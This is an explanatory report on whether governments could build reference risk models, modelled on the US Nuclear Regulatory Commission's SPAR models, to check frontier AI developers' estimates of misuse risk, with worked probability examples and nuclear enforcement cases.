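# Government reference risk models for checking frontier AI developers' risk estimates

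## What is a reference risk model, and why would a government keep one?

A reference risk model is a structured calculation of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. A public body keeps the model in a standard form and runs it itself to compare the result with a company's figure. The clearest example comes from nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own risk model for every operating American reactor, called a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model. NRC staff use these models when they judge the calculations of the companies licensed to run the plants (the licensees).

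Frontier AI raises the same problem in a less settled form. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (the developers) decide for themselves whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. They also decide whether their safeguards, the measures meant to stop such misuse, are good enough. A public body that wants to check these judgments has to start from the developer's own analysis, and often has little else.

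An outsider has almost no way to check a single risk figure, such as one chance in ten thousand per year. The company may have left out a kind of accident, borrowed an optimistic failure rate or mistyped a cell in a spreadsheet, and the outsider couldn't tell from the figure. Such errors can happen without dishonesty. Engineers who designed a system tend to carry their design assumptions into the risk calculation, and their employer would prefer a low number.

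In most dangerous industries, someone outside the company has the final say on safety. The journalist David Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that pharmaceutical companies may not approve their own drugs and Boeing may not certify its own planes. The US aviation regulator does delegate a good deal of certification work to Boeing's own employees, but it keeps the final say. Frontier AI developers mostly make the final decision themselves. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a summary of a British parliamentary inquiry, developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe AI models, yet they apply different safety thresholds and each judges whether its own systems meet them.

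In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. It proposes comparing AI models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it treats as a rough equivalent of IQ. A government might use perplexity to decide which AI models deserve attention, but not to estimate how likely a harm is, because that also depends on who wants to cause it, what else stands in their way and how well the safeguards hold. A government that ran the same risk model on every developer's products would have a common measure of the risk of harm.

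### How a probabilistic risk assessment arrives at a number

The NRC and its licensees both use risk models based on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that lists accident scenarios and estimates the likelihood and consequences of each.

Suppose a household wants to know how often a fire will spread out of its kitchen. The scenario starts with an initiating event, which here is a pan of oil catching fire. Say this happens once every twenty years, a frequency of 0.05 per year. The cook may smother the flames at once, but fails to one time in ten, usually because they have left the room. If the cook fails, the smoke alarm should sound, but one time in ten it does not. If it does sound, someone should get back in time with a fire blanket, but two times in ten nobody does.

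An event tree is a diagram of these steps in order, with a fork at each one for success or failure. Two of its paths end with fire in the hallway:

- The cook fails, the alarm sounds and help comes too late: 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.0009 per year.
- The cook fails and the alarm stays silent, in which case the fire always spreads: 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005 per year.

Added together, they give 0.0014 per year, or about one spreading fire in 700 years. In general form, with *f* for the frequency of the initiating event on path *i* and each *p* for the probability of the next step on that path, the total frequency is

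$$F = \sum_i f_i \times p_{i1} \times p_{i2} \times \cdots \times p_{in}$$

The one-in-ten probability that the alarm fails comes from a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to its causes, whereas an event tree works forward from the initiating event. The alarm stays silent if its battery is flat (probability 0.08) *or* its sensor is clogged (0.02). Because either cause is enough, the probabilities roughly add, to 0.10. (The exact answer is 0.0984, because sometimes both happen at once.) When a failure requires two causes together, their probabilities multiply, which is why backup systems look very good on paper. An alarm on mains power with a backup battery loses its supply only if there is a power cut (0.01) *and* the battery is flat (0.08), which has a probability of 0.0008.

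A PRA's results can look better than they are, even when the arithmetic is correct. The most common way this happens is that the probabilities are multiplied without each one taking account of the events before it. If the cook who wandered off was wearing headphones, and half of all working alarms go unheard in such cases, the chance of an effective warning drops from 0.9 to 0.45. The total risk then more than doubles, from 0.0014 to 0.0032 per year, although no single component has got worse.

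A nuclear PRA has the same structure but far more branches. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013) describes the basic kind, a Level 1 PRA. Analysts trace how the plant's systems and operators respond to various initiating events, identify the sequences that end in damage to the reactor core, and add up their frequencies. The result is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. A later stage estimates the consequences. In the kitchen example, that stage would add the repair bill. If a spreading fire costs £40,000, the household's expected loss is £56 a year.

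The same exercise shows where the risk comes from, which is often more useful to know than the total. A perfect smoke alarm would cut the household's figure only from 0.0014 to 0.0010, but a cook who failed half as often would halve the original figure.

In AI, the initiating event might be a criminal group's decision to attack a power company, and the branches would be the steps of the attack. The group has some chance of succeeding without the AI model being assessed (the baseline), and the AI model may raise that chance (the uplift). Developers and governments today mostly run capability tests, which are standard sets of tasks that measure what an AI model can do. A good result on a hacking test bears on only one or two branches of the tree. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that the institute could not turn test results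 into assessments of risk without detailed and rigorous risk modelling, and that it had started to map the pathways from capability to harm.

### Three ways to check someone else's figure

Suppose the household sends its estimate of 0.0014 to an insurer. The insurer can read the household's reasoning, re-run the calculation, or build its own risk model of kitchen fires. These checks catch different mistakes, though people tend to call all of them "independent verification".

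**Reviewing the reasoning** means going through the documents. A competent reviewer could spot the missing headphones, or ask why there is no scenario for an electrical fire, but cannot see whether the household did what it wrote down. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, makes much the same point about tests of AI models. It explains that a review of methods can show where a developer systematically over- or underestimates a risk, for example by testing general microbiology when the worry is the ability to build a weapon. Such a review will not find implementation errors, or problems that only appear when somebody runs the test. A reviewer also works within the company's framing, and a well-written document makes its omissions hard to notice.

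Re-running the company's risk model finds errors such as a mistyped spreadsheet cell. It also lets the checker change one input at a time and see how far the total moves, which soon shows whether a reassuring result depends on a single optimistic assumption. The Frontier Model Forum reports that repeating a developer's tests reveals subtle problems of this kind, including scoring methods with unrecognised biases and AI models whose answers shift with small changes in wording. Repeated tests can give varying results because an AI model may answer the same question differently each time, whereas a risk model with fixed inputs should return the same total. That consistency is also the method's weakness, because if the company left out a source of risk, the re-run will leave it out too.

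**Running one's own risk model** is the only one of these checks that starts from a separate list of scenarios and separate numbers. It can reveal omissions that neither the company nor a reader of its documents noticed, and it lets the checker form an expectation before seeing the company's figure. It still fails wherever the two models share a source. If an insurer takes the frequency of pan fires from the household's own diary, it also takes on any errors in the diary, so agreement between the two totals is weak evidence that either is right.

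A gap between the totals also doesn't show who is right. The insurer may have used national averages for a house with an unusually careful cook. Nuclear engineers accept this limit. The outside experts who reviewed two SPAR models in 2009 concluded, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that the models were an appropriate tool for checking a plant owner's PRA and prompting questions about it. A regulator with only the owner's document has a much harder time knowing which questions to ask.

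An independent risk model is different from an independent test. A government body that runs its own hacking exercises on an AI model gets a useful number that the developer did not produce, but that number is only one input to a risk estimate. Someone still has to decide what it implies about the frequency of successful attacks, and if only the developer does so, the most contestable part of the calculation remains unchecked.

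A private firm could in principle keep an independent risk model too. The AI Security Institute counts independence from the developer as a strength of all outside evaluators, and the only further advantage it claims for state bodies is national security expertise. That expertise may matter more for a risk model than for a test, because detailed risk modelling often requires, in the institute's words, "highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and about threat actors". A developer knows its AI model far better than any ministry does, but it probably knows much less about how many groups are trying to obtain a pathogen. Like the 0.05 in the kitchen example, that number multiplies everything else in the estimate.

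### The public bodies that might do it

Three public bodies are the obvious candidates, and their positions differ a good deal.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, is the largest technical operation. It tests the most powerful AI models before their release. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI is not a regulator and has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's inquiry mentioned above, lists the lack of this power and the lack of independent verification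 of safety claims among the country's main gaps. The committee wants a separate regulator with enforcement powers, with AISI supplying the technical evidence. In *Early lessons*, AISI judged the science too young for independent testing to certify that a system is safe.

The American counterpart has had three names in three years. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Nextgov, *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This is probably because President Trump told federal agencies, in an executive order of 29 September 2026, to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial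 intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

The centre's work has changed less than its name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an odd task for a neutral checker.

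CAISSI is also small and unsettled. An Associated Press story of November 2026, reprinted as La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reported that it had funding of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. NIST has, however, issued guidance under the centre's new name on how to prepare for incidents during AI training and testing. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, and critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the industry. A reference risk model depends on the inputs people choose for it, so even one built independently of developers could be subject to political influence.

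The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three that enforces a law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and the Commission can fine those that do not. The AI Office can therefore demand analysis that the British and American bodies have to request. But it still needs something to compare a developer's risk assessment with in order to judge it.

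### The question, and what an answer has to show

Bodies like these might be able to keep reference risk models of the main harms from frontier AI and use them to check developers' figures, as the NRC checks those of reactor owners. The nuclear precedent makes the idea credible, but doesn't show that it would work for AI. A reactor is a fixed object with drawings, procedures and decades of maintenance records, whereas an AI model may be a few months old, and the harms usually depend on the actions of people who are trying to stay hidden.

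A government reference risk model needs data, or at least defensible estimates, on how often the events it covers happen. It also has to match the real system and the real attackers closely, since a crude model will raise false alarms about careful developers and miss careless ones. Cost is another constraint, because the risk model goes out of date with each new AI model and the whole US centre runs on $10 million a year. Some of the inputs, such as how often a safeguard fails in ordinary use, exist only inside the companies whose figures the government wants to check, and in Britain and the United States those companies can currently decline to provide them.

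## How do the US nuclear regulator's own risk models work?

The NRC faces a similar difficulty, since much of what it knows about a reactor comes from the company that runs it, but it built its own risk models anyway. In 1975 it published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full PRA of American nuclear plants. In 1978 a review group was unsure whether the study had listed every important accident sequence, and urged the NRC to apply the same methods to mishaps as they occurred. *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (Coyne, 2024) traces the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, set up in 1979, to that advice. In the early 1980s staff analysed mishaps with two sets of simplified event trees, which later grew into the SPAR models.

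The NRC began using its risk models more in April 2000, when it started to rely more on risk figures in overseeing operating plants. By 2007, according to the NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, it had completed a first full set of 72 SPAR models for the 103 reactors then operating.

Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, builds and updates the SPAR models for the NRC. This work dates to the late 1990s, according to *Watching trends*, an article for the laboratory (Wald, 2023). The laboratory also manages SAPHIRE, the computer program that stores the event trees and fault trees and calculates the results. To see how a broken pump changes a plant's risk, an analyst marks the pump as failed, and SAPHIRE recalculates the total. In 2017 SAPHIRE's developers raised the number of accident sequences it can store from 2 million to 4.5 million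 because the risk models kept growing.

### What the SPAR models cover

Coyne counted 67 SPAR models in October 2024, covering every operating American plant. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) gives the number of operating reactors as 95. The NRC needs fewer models than reactors because similar reactors at one site can share a model. If they differ in ways that affect the risk, the NRC gives them separate models, as it did for the two units at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

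All 67 SPAR models estimate core damage frequency from internal events, such as a burst pipe or a failed pump, and from high winds and earthquakes. Only 23 include fire. Coverage was narrower in 2015, when 22 of the 75 models then in use covered fires and external hazards.

The fire sections are less independent than the rest. When NRC staff added fire to the SPAR model for the Vogtle plant in Georgia, they took the scenarios from the licensee's own fire analysis. Such analyses contain thousands of fire sequences, and the staff mainly worked on merging similar ones into a manageable number. Staff can use the resulting model to assess the effect of a broken pump during a fire the licensee identified, but not to find fires the licensee missed.

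Most SPAR models also stop at core damage. A Level 2 PRA goes on to estimate the release of radioactive material from the containment building, and a Level 3 PRA estimates the resulting harm to people and land. The NRC has extended a few SPAR models to Level 2, including one for the newer AP1000 reactor design. Its Level 3 work covers a single site, Vogtle, and has been slow. In 2019 the NRC aimed to publish the results in the 2022 financial year, according to its *Operating Reactors Sub-Arena*, a year-by-year log of the agency's risk projects. By 2021 the target had moved to 2023 or early 2024, and in October 2024 Coyne was still describing progress toward completion.

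So the NRC's routine check focuses far more on how often a core would be damaged than on how many people would be harmed. That makes the nuclear programme a good precedent for estimating how likely an AI harm is, but less so for estimating its size.

The programme was still running in 2026. In *System Study*, Ma (2025) used new SPAR models with updated failure data to evaluate the emergency power systems of 93 reactors. In June 2026 the NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the latest in the series that began the effort.

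### Shared conventions, pooled data and plant-specific wiring

Every SPAR model uses the same naming scheme, the same approach to drawing event trees, and a common set of figures for how often accidents start, equipment fails and operators make mistakes. The NRC's 2015 *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* says the models were standardised because a few analysts have to cover about 80 different US reactor designs. An analyst who knows one SPAR model can open another without relearning its names and basic assumptions.

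Each SPAR model represents a specific plant's pumps, their electricity supply, the valves that connect them, and the emergency procedures operators follow. Analysts must also decide how much of this equipment has to work. If a plant has three cooling pumps, the risk depends heavily on whether the core needs one of them or two. NRC staff test such assumptions with MELCOR, a computer simulation of severe accidents. They used simulations of the Byron plant in Illinois to check the assumptions for a group of similar Westinghouse reactors, after allowing for differences between the plants.

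The shared failure rates come from the whole industry's experience. When a pump fails to start during a test, the plant reports it, and the failure is pooled with those of similar pumps at other plants. Wald describes how Idaho's engineers count how often such pumps were supposed to start and how often they didn't. If pumps of one kind failed 15 times in 10,000 attempts (invented figures), the estimated chance of failure would be 0.0015. No single plant could produce a reliable estimate this way, because a given pump might go years without failing.

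The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, collects the raw reports from its members in a database. Because the reports contain commercial secrets, the NRC and the Idaho laboratory publish only industry averages that identify no plant. This gives the regulator the detail it needs and lets outsiders see the averages used in the calculation.

Averaging data across plants makes a badly maintained plant look better than it is and a well-maintained one look worse. The NRC allows an analyst to substitute a plant's own data when its record differs substantially from the average and the difference could noticeably change the risk, but it expects this to be rare. An NRC project manager or technical monitor must approve any permanent change, and the developers must document it visibly in the SPAR model. Without these restrictions, any licensee could argue for a lower risk estimate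 after a good year.

Human errors are harder to count than pump failures. SPAR models contain a probability for each important action that operators might get wrong, and the NRC acknowledges that a shortage of data threatens the credibility of these estimates. To improve them, it developed a system for recording how control-room crews perform in simulator exercises and persuaded several plants to use it, including some run by the Taiwan Power Company. These estimates are the nuclear input most like those an AI risk model would need, because they concern what people do under pressure.

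Each SPAR model comes with a manual that lists the assumptions behind every tree, the data and their sources, and the chances of repairing a generator or recovering outside power in time, according to the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events Handbook* (2010). An appendix to the manual lists the differences between the SPAR model and the licensee's PRA, so that analysts don't mistake a known difference in method for a new safety problem.

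### Keeping the risk models true to the plants

An outdated risk model of a plant can be as misleading as one with a wrong failure rate. In 2006 the NRC's Inspector General, its internal auditor, recommended a formal written process for keeping each model consistent with its plant as built and operated. The NRC responded with a quality assurance plan, which it revised in 2013.

The plan gives each plant one "model of record", the current approved version. Analysts may alter a copy to study a particular event, but this doesn't change the model of record. An analyst who finds an error enters it in a database. The developers must track any error that could noticeably affect the results until they have corrected it or shown it to be insignificant, and they must warn other users of serious errors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for documentation good enough that an experienced outsider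 could substantially reconstruct the main results with reasonable effort.

The plan calls for less scrutiny of risks that are less well understood. SPAR models of internal events generally get internal and external peer review, while the sections on fires, earthquakes and shutdown generally get a limited review, partly because there may be little to compare them with. In extreme cases, the NRC lets a reviewer rely on expert judgment about whether the result is reasonable.

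The NRC holds its own risk models, called SPAR models, to a lower standard than the models it checks. It generally aims for Category I, the least demanding grade in the industry's standard for probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), and accepts that SPAR models will fall short of even that in places. A licensee that wants to use its PRA to justify a change to its licence must meet stricter requirements. The NRC uses SPAR models mostly to sort events and violations by importance, and a rough answer is often good enough for that. SPAR models usually have less detailed fault trees than licensees' PRAs, though some treat power losses and shared causes of failure more fully.

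The SPAR models' weak point is keeping up with changes at the plants. In 2013 the NRC admitted to practical limits on tracking changes at more than 100 reactors. It asked its developers at least to record the approximate date of the plant design in each model and to keep a list of known changes not yet included. The staff's goal was 10 to 12 significant updates a year, but in 2015 they completed only six because they were short of resources. Coyne reports a plan to double the rate to twelve a year. Updating all 67 models once would take about eleven years at six a year and more than five at twelve.

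The staff make many smaller changes in between, with 226 formal modifications in 2019 and 173 in 2021. Some reflected new equipment, such as the portable pumps and generators that plants acquired after the Fukushima accident. Others added a feature that an analyst needed to study a particular event. The NRC therefore gives priority to the parts of a risk model that somebody is about to use. That works for reactors, which change far more slowly than AI models do.

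Much of the updating also depends on licensees voluntarily sending the results of their own PRAs. In 2023 the staff used such information to update seven SPAR models. The outside reviewers who endorsed SPAR models as a check on licensees qualified their verdict, saying the models were appropriate within the constraints on the Idaho laboratory's access to data and resources.

The handbook contains pages of checklists for confirming that a SPAR model matches the plant as it was on the day of an event. It also includes a warning, borrowed from the software company Oracle, that a system that passes every checklist "merely proves that it has passed the checklists".

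### Rating an inspection finding

If an inspector finds that a plant neglected a backup generator and that it would not have worked for the past 60 days, the NRC uses its Significance Determination Process to decide how serious the failing is. Staff screen out minor findings with simple questions. A senior reactor analyst, a specialist who has passed a demanding qualification programme, runs the SPAR model for the more serious ones.

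The numbers in this example are invented. A plant loses its outside power supply 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It has two backup generators, and the chance that both fail is 0.003. If they do, the crew has a few hours to restore power before the core overheats, and fails one time in ten. The core damage frequency from this sequence is

$$0.03 \times 0.003 \times 0.1 = 0.000009 \text{ per year,}$$

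or nine in a million. While one generator is broken, everything depends on the other, which fails one time in twenty:

$$0.03 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.00015 \text{ per year.}$$

The plant ran at this higher risk for only 60 days, so the analyst takes the difference and scales it by the share of the year:

$$(0.00015 - 0.000009) \times \frac{60}{365} \approx 0.000023.$$

The finding added about 2.3 in 100,000 to the plant's chance of core damage that year. The NRC sorts these increases into four colour bands, each ten times as wide as the one below. In this example, the colour depends on how long the generator was out of service.

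| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Length of outage in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Green | below 1 in a million | under 3 days |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 to 26 days |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 26 to 259 days |
| Red | above 1 in 10,000 | over 259 days |

At 60 days the finding is yellow, the second most serious colour. Anything above green brings extra inspection and counts against the plant in its annual assessment. Nuclear News reported that 90 of the 95 reactors were in the best category in the 2025 assessments, so a yellow finding would make a plant stand out. When the analysis points to a colour above green, the NRC asks for the licensee's view before deciding, and the two sometimes disagree about the risk figure.

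The probability that both generators fail depends partly on the analyst's judgment. If each fails one time in twenty for unrelated reasons, the probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The example uses 0.003 because the failures might share a cause, such as contaminated fuel. When one generator is known to have failed through poor maintenance, a shared cause becomes more likely, since the same crew probably maintained the other. If the analyst doubles the second generator's failure probability to 0.1, the added risk rises to about 4.8 in 100,000. The result is still yellow here, but near a boundary, a judgment like this would decide the colour. The NRC published a separate guide in 2018 on how analysts should treat shared causes in these cases.

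A real SPAR model would also include defences that the example leaves out, such as a cooling pump that runs on the reactor's own steam and needs no generator. It would add up the effect of the broken generator on every sequence that involves it.

### Studying events and responding to incidents

The Accident Sequence Precursor programme uses the same SPAR models on a wider set of cases. Staff rate an inspection finding only when the licensee did something wrong, but they also study precursors that were nobody's fault, such as when lightning cut the power or several faults overlapped. They review the reports that licensees must file about unusual events. In 2024 they received 165 reports, screened out 141 and analysed the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

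If the power actually fails at the invented plant, the analyst leaves out the 0.03 because the event has happened. With both generators in working order, the chance of core damage is then 0.003 × 0.1, or 3 in 10,000. With one generator already out, it is 0.05 × 0.1, or 5 in 1,000. The NRC calls an event a precursor when this probability reaches about one in a million, and a significant precursor, which it reports to Congress, when it reaches one in a thousand. The same power cut would be a precursor in both cases, but the NRC would report it to Congress only in the second.

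The programme also checks the risk models, as the 1978 advice intended. If real plants kept coming close to accidents through sequences that the SPAR models treated as negligible, the NRC would have reason to doubt the models. AI has no comparable stream of standardised near-miss reports, so a government would have much less real-world evidence for correcting a reference risk model for AI.

The NRC also uses SPAR models to decide how to respond in the first days after an incident, under a procedure called Management Directive 8.3. The choices range from a special inspection to a full incident investigation team. An analyst estimates from the available facts how close the event came to core damage, and managers weigh the estimate alongside criteria that don't depend on a number. The estimate has to be quick, so it helps that the agency already has a working risk model of the plant and doesn't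 have to wait a year for someone to draw the fault trees.

All three groups of analysts work from the same handbook and reuse one another's results. For example, nine of the precursor analyses for 2006 took their figures from the rating of inspection findings.

### Spain's generic risk model

Spain's nuclear regulator, the Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear (CSN), at first worked with the licensees' own PRAs, which it assessed and periodically inspected. *Standardized Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (Meléndez, Sánchez-Perea and colleagues, 2022) explains that even after peer review, a regulator finds it very difficult to manage the many assumptions in someone else's risk model. The CSN decided to build its own, called SPAR-CSN, with the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid.

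It began with a single reactor type, the Westinghouse design with three cooling loops, and a composite plant that did not match any real one. The team compared the event trees, fault trees and operator actions in the Spanish licensees' PRAs with those in American SPAR models. Where they differed, the CSN's experts chose a common practice. The resulting model has 14 main event trees, 18 safety systems and 1,381 basic events, such as a valve sticking. The team took equipment failure rates from published American data and timed the operator actions from Spanish plant documents, so it did not need to build a national database first.

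The core damage frequency in the generic risk model is 1.3 in 100,000 per year. The model's frequency for losing outside power is 0.031 times a year, almost the same as the 0.03 in the invented example above, but its core damage frequency from that cause is only about 4.5 in ten million per year. The invented plant's figure was twenty times as high, partly because the plant had so few lines of defence.

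The team then adapted the generic version to one Spanish plant and tried both on real events. *Application Of The Generic And Specific SPAR-CSN Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (Herrero-Otero, Meléndez and colleagues, 2022) examines the 2011 earthquake that cut outside power to the two reactors at North Anna in Virginia. Four generators started, and one failed 49 minutes later because of a coolant leak. The generic version gave the first reactor a core damage probability of 1.7 in 10,000, close to the 2 in 10,000 in the American analysis. The match is encouraging, but the two analyses are not fully independent because both used American failure data.

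The team could also use its own risk model to estimate the effect of the crew taking longer to restore power. The batteries in the SPAR-CSN model last 5.2 hours. If the power had stayed off longer than that, the probability would have risen to 2.4 in 1,000, about fifteen times as high.

The plant-specific version gave 3.3 in 10,000 for the same event, twice the generic result, because it included a room cooler failure that the generic version left out. For a second event, in which a cooling pump stopped because it was turning too fast, the plant-specific version gave a figure two and a half times the generic one, because it assigned a higher probability to operators making one mistake after another. The generic version was a quick way for Spain to get its own risk model, but it gave the lower figure for both events.

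## What happens when the regulator's figure and the plant's figure differ?

Suppose the company that owns the invented plant objects to its yellow rating. It points out that the NRC's analyst ignored a buried cable from a nearby hydroelectric station, which the crew could connect if both generators failed. The company reckons the crew would fail to connect it one time in ten. Core damage now requires that failure as well, so both frequencies in the calculation shrink to a tenth:

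$$(0.000015 - 0.0000009) \times \frac{60}{365} \approx 0.0000023.$$

The added risk falls from 23 in a million to 2.3 in a million, and the rating drops from yellow to white. The two sides can agree on every failure rate in the original tree and still get estimates that differ by a factor of ten, so they have to settle whether the cable counts and how often the crew would fail to connect it. If the crew would fail one time in two, because nobody has practised connecting it in the dark, the added risk is about 12 in a million and the finding stays yellow.

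NRC staff told the agency's Office of the Inspector General that differences come largely from the conditions and inputs each side assumes, rather than from the risk model itself (*Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process*, 2017). The distinction is not always clear, since an assumption that analysts build permanently into a SPAR model becomes part of it. It still matters in a dispute, because the two sides can bring evidence about one assumption at a time.

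### A cracked fuel pipe at V.C. Summer

On 2 November 2022, fuel began to leak from a cracked pipe during a 24-hour test of one of the two emergency generators at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina. The leak grew, and operators shut the engine down after about six hours. Parts of the same fuel system had cracked in 2003, 2014 and 2020. Each time the licensee, Dominion Energy, replaced the broken part and left the design largely as it was.

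The NRC's analyst had to decide how long the generator had been unfit for an emergency. The crack presumably grew only while the engine ran, so the analyst counted back 162 days through the log, until the running time reached the 24 hours that a generator is expected to last in the SPAR model. For each part of that period, the analyst assumed the generator would run for the hours it had left, from 19 in early June down to nine by late October. Idaho National Laboratory also helped add to the model an underground power supply from the switchyard of a nearby hydroelectric station, a real counterpart to the invented cable.

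The analyst in the NRC inspection report *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023) estimated the added core damage frequency at 2.9 in 100,000 per year, which falls in the NRC's yellow range. Nearly all of it came from fires that could cut the plant's normal outside power. The analyst then reran the calculation with some assumptions changed.

| Assumption | Added core damage frequency, per 100,000 years |
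|---|---|
| NRC's best estimate | 2.9 |
| No allowance for the hours the generator could still run | 4.2 |
| Crew twice as likely to fail to connect the underground supply | 5.8 |
| No portable backup equipment | 3.2 |
| Dominion's own values for the main disputed inputs | 3.6 |

All five results are yellow, and Dominion's own values gave a higher figure than the NRC's best estimate. Dominion assumed a 1.6 percent chance that operators would fail to control a steam-driven cooling pump after the batteries ran out, against 30 percent in the SPAR model. But it was more pessimistic about the underground supply (7.4 percent against 4.4), which affected the result more. Dominion's preliminary estimate from its own risk model also fell in the same range as the NRC's.

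The two figures diverged when Dominion's consultants revised the company's risk model for the case. Carr (2023), in *Regulatory Conference Supporting Documentation*, sent the NRC their analysis on Dominion's behalf. Its main change was to count the plant's post-Fukushima portable pumps and generators, which Dominion's risk model had left out. The NRC had already counted the portable equipment, but it made little difference because, in the NRC's main accident sequences, the steam-driven pump failed early and the core overheated before anyone could connect the equipment. The consultants assumed that the damaged generator would run for six hours before failing, powering the ordinary cooling pumps while the reactor's leftover heat declined. Their simulation gave the crew roughly another six hours to get water flowing again.

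The NRC lowered its assessment after the regulatory conference, citing new information that included the six-hour analysis. The finding became white, which required the estimate to fall by about two-thirds. According to Newsday, a leader at a watchdog group objected that the problem had lasted long enough to deserve the more serious rating.

The NRC had itself assumed nine hours of running at the end of the period, so the six hours alone can't have been decisive. The new claim seems to have been about what a crew could do in that time. It was reasonable, and the NRC's analyst had already noted that it might lower the estimate. But Carr's attachment openly lists "refinements to reduce the calculated conditional increase in risk" as part of the consultants' task. They walked through the turbine building and removed fire scenarios that could not reach particular cables. They also chose not to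 count some equipment that might have lowered the figure further. A company facing a yellow finding has good reason to look for pessimistic assumptions in its risk model and much less reason to look for optimistic ones. The NRC had its own figure before the company began this search.

### Floodwater at Arkansas Nuclear One

The disagreement at Arkansas Nuclear One went the other way. NRC inspectors found missing seals, open drains and other gaps through which a flood could reach safety equipment at both reactors, and most of these gaps dated from construction. According to NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2015), Entergy, the licensee, estimated that floods from outside added 0.8 in a million per year to the core damage frequency of each reactor, and that burst pipes inside the plant brought the total for Unit 2 to 1.4 in a million. Those estimates would have made Unit 1 green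 and Unit 2 white, but the NRC rated both yellow.

Entergy and the NRC disagreed partly about how often the site would flood. Entergy's best estimate was that water would rise above ground level at the plant once in about 870,000 years, and its more cautious estimate was once in 69,000. It had extrapolated both from a much shorter record of rain and river flow. The NRC replied that hydrologists don't trust such methods for floods much rarer than once in 10,000 years. It refused to rely on any estimate rarer than once in 100,000 years, and used Entergy's more cautious estimate in its own calculation.

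The rest of the difference concerned what the crew could do during a flood. Entergy put the combined failure probability of its plans for feeding water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, at 5 percent. NRC inspectors reviewed those plans after the conference. One plan relied on a water pressure of 76 pounds per square inch, but plant records suggested 60, and a valve that might fail open would lower it by up to five more. That was too little to push water into the steam generators without further action by the crew. Entergy had also timed the delivery of a portable pump at one hour, but on dry ground. The road to the plant lies a foot lower than the plant, and a driver in floodwater could not see its edges. The inspectors thought the job could take more than seven hours. The NRC put the chance that the pump plan would fail at 37 percent for Unit 1 and 85 percent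 for Unit 2.

With these inputs, the NRC's calculation gave a yellow rating for Unit 2 but only white for Unit 1. Even with decades of data on nuclear power, the NRC has a procedure for cases where the numbers are too uncertain to decide the rating. It used that procedure to rate Unit 1 yellow, mainly because the flood frequency was in doubt and there was no long-term plan for keeping the reactor supplied with water.

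The NRC won this argument because its inspectors could compare a claimed water pressure with the plant's records and question the operations managers, not because of its SPAR models. Without that right of access, the NRC would have had the company's estimate of 5 percent, its own much higher one, and no way to choose between them. A government institute checking an AI developer could easily end up in the same position.

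### Twelve disagreements, all in one direction

Two cases are too few to show how large the gaps usually are. In *Atomic Speedometers* (2015), Dave Lochbaum, who directed nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compared the two sides' figures for yellow and red findings since 2000. He likened the licensee's PRA to a driver's speedometer and the SPAR model to a police radar gun, and converted every pair of figures to miles per hour. For Watts Bar in Tennessee, the owner's speedometer showed 55 and the NRC's radar gun showed 42,853. Dividing each radar gun speed by 55 gives the ratio between the two figures.

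| Finding | NRC's figure as a multiple of the owner's |
|---|---|
| Oconee, standby shutdown facility | 2 |
| Indian Point 2, steam generator tube leak | 4.3 |
| Browns Ferry, cooling valve ("high") | 4.4 |
| Palo Verde, air in emergency cooling pipes | 6.6 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, flooding | 6.9 |
| Fort Calhoun, trip contactor | 7.1 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, dropped stator, Unit 1 | 13 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, dropped stator, Unit 2 | 16 |
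| Fort Calhoun, flooding | 38 |
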